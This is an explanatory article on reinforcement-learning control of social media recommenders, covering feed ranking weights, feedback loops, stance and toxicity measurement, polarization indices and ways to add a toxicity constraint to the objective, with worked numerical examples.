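# Reinforcement-learning control of recommender systems to reduce polarization and echo chambers without raising toxicity

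## How a feed ranker becomes a policy that learns from feedback

A recommender system selects the few items a particular person will see from a collection far too large for anyone to look through. Shops, news sites and music services all use one. On a social network, the system produces the feed, an ordered list of posts that it rebuilds each time a user visits, largely according to how likely that user is to react to each post. Critics worry that the feed shows people opinions they already hold. This may help form echo chambers, groups whose members see almost only views like their own, and increase polarization, the spread of opinions across a population.

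One proposed remedy keeps the ranking system but changes its goal. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns from the results of its choices which ones earn the most reward. A platform could define the reward so that a post scores higher for contact between people who disagree and lower for toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language. The penalty matters because people who disagree may well start insulting each other when they meet online.

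How much recommenders add to polarization is unsettled. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by researchers from universities, companies and civil society, describes the evidence as mixed. But the mechanism behind the worry is simple enough to compute by hand, and it begins with how a feed is made.

### From candidate posts to a ranked list

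X, formerly Twitter, is a good place to look, because it has published much of its ranking code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline to the components that supply it. When a user opens the For You page, the software collects some 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest from about 35 other sources that guess at the user's interests. It drops posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. A model then predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

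score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

The software then adjusts some scores, filters the posts again, and mixes the top ones with advertisements and account suggestions. Other large platforms follow much the same sequence of retrieval, ranking and re-ranking, according to *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at a Chinese university and the short-video company Kuaishou.

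The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In the 2023 version of X's ranker, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, according to Li and Gao (2026) in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. A post with a 30% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.335. A second post, with chances of 5%, 1% and 3%, would score 0.44 and rank above it. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the first post now scores 0.25 and the second 0.185, so their order flips although no prediction has changed. Li and Gao describe the predictions as forecasts of what users will do and the weights as the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth.

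Some terms in the sum do something other than reward attention. According to X's description of its 2026 code, the predicted chances that a user will block, mute or report an author have negative weights. Platforms also commonly add estimates that a post is clickbait or low-quality news, or that it comes from a fake account, which is why *Recommended Selves* (2026) separates the core ranking formula from the full one. A toxicity penalty would therefore be one more term of a familiar kind.

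### The ranker makes its own training data

A ranker learns from past reactions, and people can react only to what it has shown them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) lists the distortions this causes. A user who doesn't react to a post may have disliked it or never seen it. Posts at the top of the list get reactions regardless of their merit, which makes them look more relevant in the next round of training.

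This is a serious problem for cross-viewpoint contact. If a few early reactions suggest that a user has no interest in posts from the other side, the ranker stops showing them. It then gets no new reactions to those posts, so its estimate doesn't change even if it is wrong. Commonly used neural recommenders have no built-in exploration, and *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) warns that they can get stuck for this reason.

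The ranker also affects which users stay on the platform and supply data. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate 1,000 users in two groups of 495 and 505. At each step, each member of the smaller group has a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, and each member of the larger group has a 50% chance. Anyone who receives nothing leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, whose chance of belonging to each group equals that group's current share of users. The groups start almost equal in size, but the smaller one dwindles to a minority, so a model trained on the remaining users will learn little about it.

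### The feed as a policy

Reinforcement learning has its own words for this loop. Xia, Peng and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, set them out for a recommender. At step t the system observes a *state*, which in a feed is the record of what the user has seen and done so far. It takes an *action*, the list of posts it shows. The *environment*, here the user, reacts, which yields a *reward* such as a click and moves the system to a new state. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training looks for the policy that makes the expected sum

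r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

as large as possible. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a later reward counts beside an immediate one. A user's opinion does not appear in the state. The recommender has only its traces, in likes and replies and in how long the user lingered.

X's ranker is already a policy by this definition, since it turns a history into a list. But it learns only the predictions, and people at the company choose the weights. A reinforcement learner adjusts the policy itself to favour choices that have earned reward.

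How far ahead the learner plans makes a large difference. A contextual bandit treats every recommendation as a separate decision, using the current context to choose an action for its immediate reward without accounting for its effect on later recommendations. Full reinforcement learning treats recommendations as a sequence in which each choice changes the situation for the next. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) makes the same distinction.

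Suppose a user opens the feed once a week and each click is worth one point. Posts of kind A infuriate the user, who always clicks and then never returns. Posts of kind B get a click half the time, and the user returns the following week. A contextual bandit compares 1 with 0.5 and shows A. A learner with discount factor γ = 0.9 compares 1 with the value of showing B every week, which is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and shows B. The two choices are equal at γ = 0.5, so a learner that counts future clicks still shows A if its γ is lower than that. The horizon also matters. A learner that maximises clicks over exactly four weeks, without discounting, shows B for three weeks and A in the last, because that earns 2.5 expected clicks against 2 from B alone.

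A bandit can avoid part of this trap if its designers include predictors of long-term behaviour in the immediate reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest did this. The team wanted to reward recommendations that bring people back, but only about 4% of barely active users went on to a period of steady activity, which left little direct signal to learn from. So the team looked for behaviour within a single session that predicted this change. Saving images and following a chain of related ones predicted it. Plain clicking predicted the opposite once the team compared each user's clicks per item shown with that user's own recent baseline. The screening model was only moderately accurate and the links it found are correlations, but engagement and retention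 rose in live tests when Pinterest built rewards on them.

### What a policy can move

A policy can choose which posts each user sees, and it can also change how widely an author's posts spread. Bekavac and Mayer found that in 2023 X's code multiplied the scores of blue-checkmark accounts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. Those boosts are no longer in use, but the 2025 code by default multiplies the score of a reply from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.5625 (0.75 for coming from outside the viewer's network times 0.75 for being a reply). A policy trained to reduce abuse could similarly lower a hostile author's multiplier without deleting their posts.

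Account suggestions work more slowly and may have wider effects. X lists who-to-follow suggestions among the sources of its feed, and every suggestion a user accepts changes the pool from which later feeds draw. A policy can also set the weights in the scoring formula instead of acting on individual posts. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a learner of this kind built by Pinterest. For each request, the learner picks a set of weights to apply to an existing ranker's predictions. Its discount factor is 0, which makes it a contextual bandit.

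### Logs, simulated users and live users

Logs of past visits are the easiest data to train on because the company already has them and nobody's feed changes while the policy learns. But the logs only show how users responded to the old ranker's choices, and the new policy will choose differently. The usual correction weights each logged reward by the probability that the new policy would take the logged action, divided by the probability that the old ranker took it. If the old ranker showed an opposing post at 1% of visits and the new policy would show one at 20%, each logged case counts 20 times, so a few unusual reactions can greatly change the result. If the old ranker never showed such a post, the logs contain no reactions to reweight, and the correction can't estimate the effect of showing one.

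Pinterest dealt with this by collecting special logs in which the system had chosen among the possible weight settings uniformly at random, so every setting was well covered and its probability was known. Kuaishou did not have such logs. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that its engineers could not recover the probabilities with which their older ranking system had shown videos, so they substituted the new model's current probability, π. This type of training raises the probability of items that did well and lowers that of items that did badly, but the update for a disliked video now carried a factor of 1/π. For a video the model would show once in a thousand times, the factor is 1,000, although there is hardly any probability left to remove. The engineers replaced it with 1/(1 − π), which is almost exactly 1 for the same video, and training became more stable.

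Simulated users make it possible to try policies that no log covers, without risk to anyone. Xia and colleagues trained their policy this way because feedback from real people is expensive to collect. But a simulator is itself built from logs, so gaps in the logs limit it too. One of the two datasets behind their experiments has 27,077 users and 7,551 items but records only 0.7% of the possible user-item pairs, so the simulator has to guess the reaction for nearly every pair. A policy strongly optimized for reward will exploit the guesses that are too high. The same problem could affect PolicySim, which trains a bandit on simulated social media users.

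The same thing can happen when a learned reward model replaces the user's judgment. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a production test in which a policy that had improved on some offline reward measures produced no statistically significant change in the main measures of real engagement. A second version, which learned only from cases where the reward model was locally reliable, did better.

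Training on live users removes the need to guess how they will respond, but it exposes them to the learner's mistakes. The learner has to try actions with unknown results, and some of them will be bad. *RecoMind* (2025) cites the damage to users' experience as the reason for caution. The gain can still be large. When Kuaishou's engineers trained only on videos that the older system had chosen, video views on the main app fell by 0.9% and comments by 5.0% against the previous model. When they added videos that the new system had chosen, the same measures rose by 0.7% and 6.4%. In a later test, the complete new system handled all requests in the test group, and views of videos that had yet to find an audience dropped by 44.7% on the main app, a harm that the reward had not covered. On a political feed, the unmeasured harm could be a change in what people think, which switching the policy off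 might not undo.

### One user and one ranker

De Pasquale and colleagues give the smallest model in which such a change occurs. A platform recommends one kind of content, say political news, to a user whose opinion x lies between 0 and 1. At each step the ranker shows an item with stance r, and the opinion moves a fraction a of the way towards it:

x(t+1) = (1 − a)·x(t) + a·r(t)

The ranker is built on the assumption that people engage with what they agree with, so it shows content at 1 to users above 0.5 and content at 0 to the rest. For a user above 0.5, each step multiplies the distance to 1 by 1 − a, so after t steps the distance is (1 − a)^t times its starting value. If a is 0.1, a user who starts at 0.55 is 0.45 away from 1. Ten steps reduce that distance to 0.45 × 0.349 ≈ 0.16, which puts the user at about 0.84. A user who starts at 0.45 moves to about 0.16 in the same time, so the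 gap between the two grows from 0.10 to 0.69. After thirty steps they are at 0.98 and 0.02.

The ranker in this model has no political aim and does not learn. If users engage more with content they agree with, a policy trained on that engagement would probably arrive at the same rule.

The simplest remedy is to show some items at random. With probability e, the ranker shows an item drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 1, whose average is 0.5, regardless of the user's opinion. A user on the upper side then sees an average stance of (1 − e)·1 + e·0.5 = 1 − e/2, and their opinion settles there in expectation. On the lower side it settles at e/2. De Pasquale and colleagues plot the case e = 0.2 and describe opinions that fluctuate around intermediate values. But the expected resting points are 0.9 and 0.1, so making one item in five random only narrows the final gap from 1 to 0.8, and only a completely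 random feed closes it. Users also rarely cross the middle. With a = 0.1, someone at 0.9 would need at least six random items in a row, all near 0, and the chance of getting six random items in a row is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000.

In a simulation of 100 users over 30 steps, which the researchers repeated 200 times at different values of e, average polarization and average engagement both fall as e rises. The researchers take engagement to be proportional to x·r, which oddly means that a user at x = 0.1 who sees perfectly agreeable content (r = 0) registers no engagement. Engagement still falls as e rises, since the average of x·r over the two camps at the resting points is (1 − e + e²/2)/2, which drops from 0.5 with no random content to 0.41 at e = 0.2 and 0.25 at e = 1. The engagement values themselves mean little, because they depend on a formula chosen for simplicity.

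The model's results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that people's opinions move towards whatever they see, always at the same rate. This assumption produces the polarization and guarantees that opposing content will reverse it, so the remedy would fail for a user who becomes more entrenched when provoked. The second is that agreement alone drives engagement, though De Pasquale and colleagues concede that people also engage with posts that offend or enrage them. They also consider random content crude and prefer a ranking that guarantees a minimum of exposure to each viewpoint, because the ranker can then choose an opposing post that suits the user in other respects.

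### Reinforcement learning in production feeds

De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that reinforcement learning for recommenders is still "largely experimental" and that companies have yet to deploy it widely. Papers from the companies show that this assessment is fair for some feeds but out of date for others.

Kuaishou is the clearest counterexample. On its two main video feeds, which have 400 million daily users, a single model tuned by reinforcement learning, OneRec, matched the company's entire multi-stage ranking system on time spent in the app (*OneRec Technical Report*, 2025). By August 2025 OneRec was serving 25% of total traffic. In a week-long test, its second version, which learns from real viewers' reactions, raised time in the app by a further 0.47% on one feed and 0.74% on the other. Kuaishou considers a 0.1% gain significant. The Chinese retailer JD has also put a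 recommender tuned by reinforcement learning into full production on its homepage feed, according to *GenRec* (2026). Most of the gain in clicks came from the underlying model, which raised them by 8.5% without reinforcement learning and 9.5% with it. Taobao, another Chinese shopping platform, retrains a policy every day on live clicks, but that policy suggests search queries rather than ranking a feed (*AIGQ*, 2026).

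These companies mostly run something close to a bandit. Kuaishou's second version compares the time a user spent on a video with the time the same user spent on earlier videos of similar length. The top quarter of results counts as +1, an explicit dislike as −1, and everything else as 0. No part of that reward depends on what the user does next week. Longer horizons are rarer. *RecoMind* optimises over a whole session and improved key measures in a live test on a video platform. But Wang and colleagues at Pinterest call reinforcement learning in production difficult because it needs a great deal of interaction data, must choose among an enormous number of items, and relies on rewards that do not carry over from one part of a product to another. Zheng and colleagues (November 2026) find that applying reinforcement learning directly to the newest kind of recommender often makes training unstable.

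Outside recommendation, companies also confine the learner to a narrow component and keep the surrounding system, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The survey adds that many papers described as "real-world" report only simulator or backtest results. The policies deployed at Kuaishou are rewarded for watch time, those at Taobao for click-through, and those at Pinterest for saves and onward browsing.

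## Measuring cross-viewpoint exposure, toxicity and the spread of opinion

A platform's logs record watch time but not users' opinions. Before the platform can reward a policy for contact between people who disagree, it has to estimate each user's stance, score the replies for abuse and choose an index of how far apart opinions lie. All of these measures contain errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

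### Exposure and interaction

A stance is a user's position on one issue, usually a number from −1 (against) to +1 (for). A post crosses viewpoints if its author and its reader stand on opposite sides of zero. Researchers build two different shares on this definition:

exposure = opposing posts seen / all posts seen

interaction = reactions to opposing posts / all reactions

A feed can raise the share of posts a user sees that come from opponents (exposure) while lowering the share of the user's replies and likes that go to those posts (interaction), so whether it succeeds depends on which one is the goal. Suppose a supporter of a new law sees ten posts, two of them by opponents. The user replies angrily to both and likes two posts by fellow supporters, so exposure is 20% and interaction is 50%. The next day, five of the ten posts are by opponents. The user replies to one of these, scrolls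 past the other four and likes three posts by supporters. Exposure has risen to 50% and interaction has fallen to 25%.

Studies of echo chambers often disagree because they measure different things. Wang, Liu and colleagues report in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) that a study's conclusions depend strongly on whether it measures what people see, whom they are connected to or what they believe.

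The interaction share can also rise without any new contact between sides. If users exchange 96 reactions within their own side and 4 across, the share is 4%. If a new ranking discourages users from reacting and the 96 drop to 4, the share rises to 50%, although there are still only 4 reactions across. The share therefore means little without the raw counts. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an outcome for its simulated platform.

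The size of each camp matters too. Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter*, examined replies from 2020 and found that 33% of those by Republicans and 34% of those by Democrats crossed party lines. The parties look equally open. But Democrats made up 68% of the users with a party label, so if everyone had replied to users at random, 68% of Republicans' replies would have crossed and only 32% of Democrats' replies. Democrats crossed about as often as chance would predict, and Republicans half as often. (This is a rough comparison, because it assumes that both sides post equally often.)

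The result also depends on which kind of reaction is counted. *F*** You Biden* (Singh, Mondal and Menczer, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that people on Twitter mostly repost their own side but mention the other side more freely. An interaction share calculated from reposts will therefore make the platform look more divided than one calculated from replies, even for the same users in the same week.

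The yes-or-no rule is crude for stances near zero. It counts a meeting between stances of +0.1 and −0.1 as contact across viewpoints, but a meeting between +0.1 and +1 as contact within one side. PolicySim's reward uses a graded version, half the distance between the two stances, which gives 0.1 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second.

### How a language model infers stance

Few users state their position on a scale, so researchers now usually use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to infer it. The model receives a text, a target such as a politician or a law, and a short definition of each label, then labels the text as favour, against or neutral. Naming the target is necessary because a furious post may well support it. In a conversation, the model also needs the earlier turns, since the stance of a reply such as "exactly" depends on the message it answers.

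Because a single post is weak evidence of a person's views, Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) used posting histories from Bluesky, a social network similar to X, in *PolitiSky24*. They collected up to 1,000 recent posts from each of 8,467 users. For each user and each 2024 US presidential candidate, software retrieved the five posts that most supported the candidate and the five that most opposed the candidate. A language model then used those ten posts to label the user's stance toward the candidate. Its labels matched those of human experts 81% of the time.

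PolicySim labels its simulated users afresh in every round as −1, 0 or +1, then smooths the result to reduce noise from the model's mistakes:

new stance = 0.8 × old stance + 0.2 × new label

One wrong label moves a user only from +1 to 0.6, but a real change of opinion also registers slowly. A user who switches from +1 to −1 keeps a positive score for three rounds and crosses zero in the fourth. Until then, the software counts their contact with former allies as agreement.

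Good models rarely confuse support with opposition, and most of their errors involve the neutral label. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 2,584 Chinese conversations. Of its 655 errors, 620 involved neutral and 35 swapped favour and against. Jev, a much cheaper model built for choosing among fixed options, made 373 swaps on the same conversations. On single English texts, however, GPT-5.6 handled neutral best, so the difficulty of neutral depends on the material.

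On Bluesky, the model of Rostami and colleagues correctly classified 91% of the users who opposed a candidate, 76% of those who supported one and 67% of those who did neither. It labelled 19% of this last group as supporters, often because they had quoted the candidate or shared favourable news without comment. Some cases have no clear correct label, such as a user who planned to vote for Kamala Harris but hated her. The model labelled this user as a supporter, while the human experts chose neither.

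These errors can make people appear to have seen opposing views when they haven't. Suppose a classifier made them at the same rate on single posts, and a feed held 100 posts that mention Donald Trump without taking a side. The classifier would label about 19 of them pro-Trump and 14 anti-Trump. A Trump supporter would then appear to have 14% exposure to opposing views and a Trump opponent 19%, when the true figure for both is zero. A policy rewarded for such exposure could therefore score well by showing everyone neutral posts.

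Çetinkaya and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding the 38,614 users who scored within 0.1 of zero on a scale from −5 to +5. They found that replies were least toxic near the political centre, so excluding these users probably makes contact between the parties look somewhat more toxic than it is.

The human labels treated as correct answers are also uncertain. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which measures stances on the Israel–Gaza war in Reddit posts, reports 87% agreement between a language model and a human. But only one person labelled the posts, so it is unknown how often a second person would have disagreed.

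### What a toxicity score measures

Most studies in this field measure toxicity with Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The API's model, trained on human judgments of comments, scores a short text from 0 to 1.

A Perspective score of 0.7 does not mean that a comment has a 70% chance of being toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a critique that draws on 241 papers. If the score were a perfect probability for such a collection, the odds that a comment scoring 0.7 was toxic would be 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1. In a feed where only 5% of comments are toxic, multiplying those odds by 0.05/0.95 gives 0.12 to 1, or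 a chance of about 11%.

Researchers also use different thresholds for toxicity. Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026), in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, count a comment as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, use 0.578, the cut-off for the top tenth of their data. Çetinkaya and colleagues use 0.61 and apply it to the highest of several Perspective scores, including those for insults, threats and profanity. A comment that scores 0.6 on every attribute would therefore count as toxic in the first two studies but not in the third.

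The classifier's errors are systematic. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that it rates African-American English and reclaimed slurs as too toxic. In Jigsaw's early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. It scores each text without information about the writer or recipient, so it tends to flag arguments against hate and miss hate expressed politely. It also gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

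Perspective is particularly weak at detecting political anger. In one test on tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 score against human judgments of incivility was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags, and a perfect classifier scores 1. If both shares were one third, two thirds of the flagged tweets would be civil, and the classifier would miss two thirds of the uncivil ones. A policy trained to avoid high scores would reproduce the classifier's errors, showing fewer posts in some dialects while failing to reduce politely worded contempt.

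Comments with low toxicity scores can still divide readers. Reddit marks comments that draw many votes both for and against. Khare and colleagues found this mark on about 10% of the comments that discussed the conflict in terms of civilian harm, whether or not Perspective rated them toxic.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that later classifiers can be compared with it. They find no adequate replacement. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model's name.

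Jigsaw has retrained Perspective without always announcing it. When researchers rescored one well-known benchmark with a later version, the number of texts rated toxic fell by 49%. A reward that depends on such a service can therefore change while the policy is still learning. PolicySim's reward uses Perspective, so from January, retraining that policy will require another classifier. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026) also lists reliance on toxicity scores as one difficulty of a project that tests alternative rankings of social media posts.

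### Which replies to average

Even with a perfect classifier, one would have to decide whose toxicity to report. Let τ be the toxicity score of a post or reply and v the number of people who see it. The three common choices are:

average toxicity = sum of τ over everything posted / number of items

toxicity per cross-viewpoint reply = the same average over replies to the other side only

toxicity seen by bystanders = sum of v × τ / sum of v

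Suppose replies across viewpoints have an average toxicity score of 0.25 and other replies average 0.16. If 4% of replies cross viewpoints, the overall average is about 0.164. If a policy raises that share to 50%, the overall average rises to 0.205 even though nobody has become ruder. The overall average may also fall while people become harsher toward the other side, if they become gentler toward their own.

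The average toxicity of replies can be very different from the toxicity bystanders see. Suppose 99 mild replies score 0.1 for toxicity and reach 10 people each, while one vicious reply scores 0.9 and reaches 10,000. The average score is 0.108 across replies but 0.83 across views. Toxic replies probably get more views on real platforms too, because *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* (Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen, 2026) found that hostile users post more often and have more followers. A recommender can show toxic replies to fewer bystanders by ranking them lower, but the person under attack still receives them.

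### Are replies across party lines more toxic?

Cross-party replies on X and Twitter are modestly more toxic than same-party replies. Singh and colleagues analysed 2.4 million direct replies to political posts from the 2024 US election campaign, using a language model to assign parties and Perspective to score toxicity.

| Replies to | Median score, same party | Median score, other party |
|---|---|---|
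| Republican posts | 0.164 | 0.263 |
| Democratic posts | 0.156 | 0.237 |

The toxicity of Democrats' and Republicans' replies overlaps heavily. If you drew one reply at random from each party, the reply from the opposing party would be more toxic about 60% of the time under Republican posts and about 58% of the time under Democratic posts.

In the same study, Democrats' replies to Republicans had the highest median toxicity of the four groups, but replies to Democratic posts were more toxic overall, with a median of 0.199 against 0.178 for Republican posts. The overall medians also depend on how many replies each group sent. Republicans sent 756,671 replies to Democratic posts, 3.7 times as many as Democrats sent to Republican posts, and these made up two thirds of all replies to Democratic posts.

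The gap may be somewhat overstated because the language model used the reply itself to assign its author a party, and its instructions listed anger at Democrats as a sign of a Republican. An abusive reply to a Democrat was therefore more likely to count as cross-party, regardless of the author's actual party. Singh and colleagues gave each author the party suggested by most of that author's replies, but the Republican accounts that replied to Democrats averaged fewer than three such replies each, so a single abusive reply could strongly affect which party an account was assigned.

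Çetinkaya and colleagues avoid this circularity by inferring party from the accounts a user follows. They still find more toxicity across party lines, but the difference can be very small. Among repliers near the political centre, 3.1% of cross-party replies were toxic, compared with 2.7% of other replies. Toxicity also depended heavily on the subject. People discussed health insurance and schools across party lines with little abuse, while arguments about gender and race were toxic even though relatively few of them crossed party lines. Singh and colleagues also cite a study of nine countries that found more toxicity between political groups than within them.

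Lee and Kim collected 1.85 million YouTube comments posted around a presidential debate in September 2024. People who commented on both liberal and conservative channels had an average toxicity of 0.247, between the averages for those who commented only on liberal channels (0.252) and only on conservative ones (0.215). These averages compare people rather than replies, so someone who is pleasant on friendly channels and abusive on hostile ones gets a middling score. Lee and Kim also gathered the comments about a month later, when moderators had probably removed some of the worst.

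Which party's supporters receive more toxic replies can depend on the platform. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) found that replies to Democrats were more toxic than replies to Republicans on Twitter, but less toxic on Reddit.

The higher toxicity of these replies may come from contact with opponents provoking people, or from abusive people being more likely to seek out opponents. Mamakos and Finkel (2023), in *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic*, found support for the second explanation on Reddit, where toxic users were especially likely to join partisan discussions. If that is the main cause, a recommender that shows opposing posts to ordinary users should produce milder replies than one would expect from the current figures.

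Khare and colleagues come closest to separating the two because they compare the same people in different communities. They followed 1,560 Reddit users who discussed the India–Pakistan conflict both inside and outside their usual group of communities. Outside that group, the users' opposition to the other side rose from 0.342 to 0.380 on the researchers' measure, but slightly fewer of their comments attacked a person or group. However, these users chose when to leave their usual communities, whereas a recommender would make that choice for people who had not asked for it.

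### How far apart opinions are

The simplest index of polarization is the standard deviation of stance. With n users, stances s₁ to sₙ and mean m, it is

σ = √[((s₁ − m)² + … + (sₙ − m)²) / n]

A second index ignores the mean and measures distance from neutral:

P = (s₁² + … + sₙ²) / n

The two measures satisfy P = σ² + m², where m is the average opinion, so they are equal only when that average is neutral. Two invented towns of five people each show how much the measures can differ.

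| | Stances | Mean | σ | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Town B | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

Town A is more polarized by σ because its people disagree with one another, while Town B is more polarized by P because nearly everyone there holds a strong view, even though it is the same view.

PolicySim's results include an example of this. Without the learned policy, the simulated users had a mean stance of 0.014, a σ of 0.47 and a P of 0.22. With it, the mean was 0.376, σ was 0.48 and P was 0.37. Because σ hardly differs, it would not show on its own that the population had moved a long way towards one side.

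The value of σ also doesn't measure whether people have formed camps. A population spread evenly from −1 to +1 has a σ of 0.58, and so does one split equally between −0.58 and +0.58 with nobody in the middle. Most people would call only the second polarized. Even if every user were neutral, a classifier with the Bluesky error rates would mislabel enough of them to produce a σ of 0.57.

Group separation measures division into camps directly, by subtracting one group's mean stance from the other's. It works best when the groups come from outside information, such as party membership. If an analyst instead splits the population at zero, the evenly spread population produces two groups with means of −0.5 and +0.5, a gap of 1.0, even though it has no real camps. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation within each group helps distinguish the two cases, because the even spread then scores about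 3.5 and tight camps score far higher.

None of these indices measures affective polarization, which is dislike of the other side rather than disagreement with it. Researchers usually measure it with a survey question called the feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The index is the rating of their own party minus the rating of the other. It can fall even when people like the other party no better than before. If someone's ratings go from 80 and 20 to 60 and 20, the index drops from 60 to 40 only because they like their own party less. The wording of the question also matters, since people may loathe a party's leader and get on well with its voters. A thermometer also requires answers from real people, so a policy would get far less feedback from it than from clicks.

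In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, Stray (2021) nevertheless suggests that platforms monitor such measures continuously and perhaps make them part of what the recommender optimises. He proposes aiming for more constructive conflict rather than less conflict. A wide spread of opinion may mean that a society is splitting into hostile blocs, and Stray notes that polarization has been linked to democratic erosion and violence. But it may also mean that minorities still hold and voice their views. Since σ is zero only when everyone agrees, a policy trained to minimise it would be rewarded for winning dissenters over or, if the index covers only people who post, for discouraging them from posting.

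Huang and colleagues call a rise in σ polarization in one of their simulations, but in the same paper they describe σ as falling under their own policy and call this greater diversity of viewpoints. A designer who wants people to keep disagreeing but stop hating each other would do better to leave σ out of the reward and track the thermometer gap and the toxicity of cross-viewpoint replies.

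## Combining the measures into one objective, and the price in engagement

A learner maximises a single number, but the goal here has two parts: more contact between people who disagree, and no more abuse than before. A designer can include the second part in the objective as a penalty, a multiplier or a hard limit, and these can lead to different choices from the same posts.

### Three ways to write "without raising toxicity"

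Suppose a ranker can show a reader one of three posts, all by authors on the opposite side. Few people answer the dull post, but those who do are polite: 20% reply, with a toxicity score of 0.05. The lively post draws replies from 90% of readers, at 0.20. Everyone replies to the inflammatory post, half of them at 0.05 and half at 0.90. Let c be 1 if the reader replies and 0 if not, and let τ be the toxicity of the reply, or 0 if there is none. The three objectives are:

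weighted penalty: maximise the average of c − λτ

multiplier: maximise the average of c × max(0, 1 − μτ)

hard limit: maximise the average of c, subject to average τ ≤ d

With λ and μ both set to 4, the first two give these scores:

| Post | Replies per reader | Toxicity per reader | Penalty score | Multiplier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Lively | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
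| Inflammatory | 1.00 | 0.475 | −0.90 | 0.40 |

The weight λ in the penalty sets how much extra contact is needed to justify a given increase in toxicity. It guarantees that no other choice offers more contact without more toxicity, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of toxicity. Raising λ from 4 to 4.2 switches the choice from the lively post to the dull one and cuts toxicity per reader from 0.18 to 0.01. The level of toxicity can't be predicted from the weight alone, because it also depends on the posts available. The formula also leaves out the feed's current level of toxicity, so a penalty alone can't express the requirement not to raise it.

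The multiplier reduces the reward for a reply to zero once its toxicity reaches 1/μ. Below that cut-off, it is equivalent to a penalty, since c(1 − 4τ) = c − 4cτ, which is why the first two rows of the table agree. Above the cut-off, the reward stays at zero, so an abusive reply counts the same as no reply. The inflammatory post therefore scores highest, because the polite half of its replies add 0.8 each and the abusive half subtract nothing.

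Only the hard limit can contain the present level of toxicity, because the designer can set d equal to it. When choices follow one another and affect later ones, the problem is a constrained Markov decision process: the learner maximises one long-run sum while keeping another below a bound. A common way to solve it is to go back to the penalty and adjust its weight during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (measured toxicity − d))

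With d = 0.05, a step of 1 and a starting weight of 4, the ranker first shows the lively post. Its toxicity is 0.13 over the limit, so λ rises to 4.13. The dull post now scores higher, so the ranker shows it instead. Its toxicity is 0.04 under the limit, so λ drops to 4.09 and the lively post returns. In the long run, about one reader in four sees the lively post, and λ stays close to 4.12, where the two posts score the same. Average toxicity is 0.05, and there are 0.36 replies per reader.

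The limit applies to average toxicity, so some readers still get the lively post. It holds only after λ has settled, and only for toxicity the classifier detects. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing until the learner in effect minimizes only toxicity.

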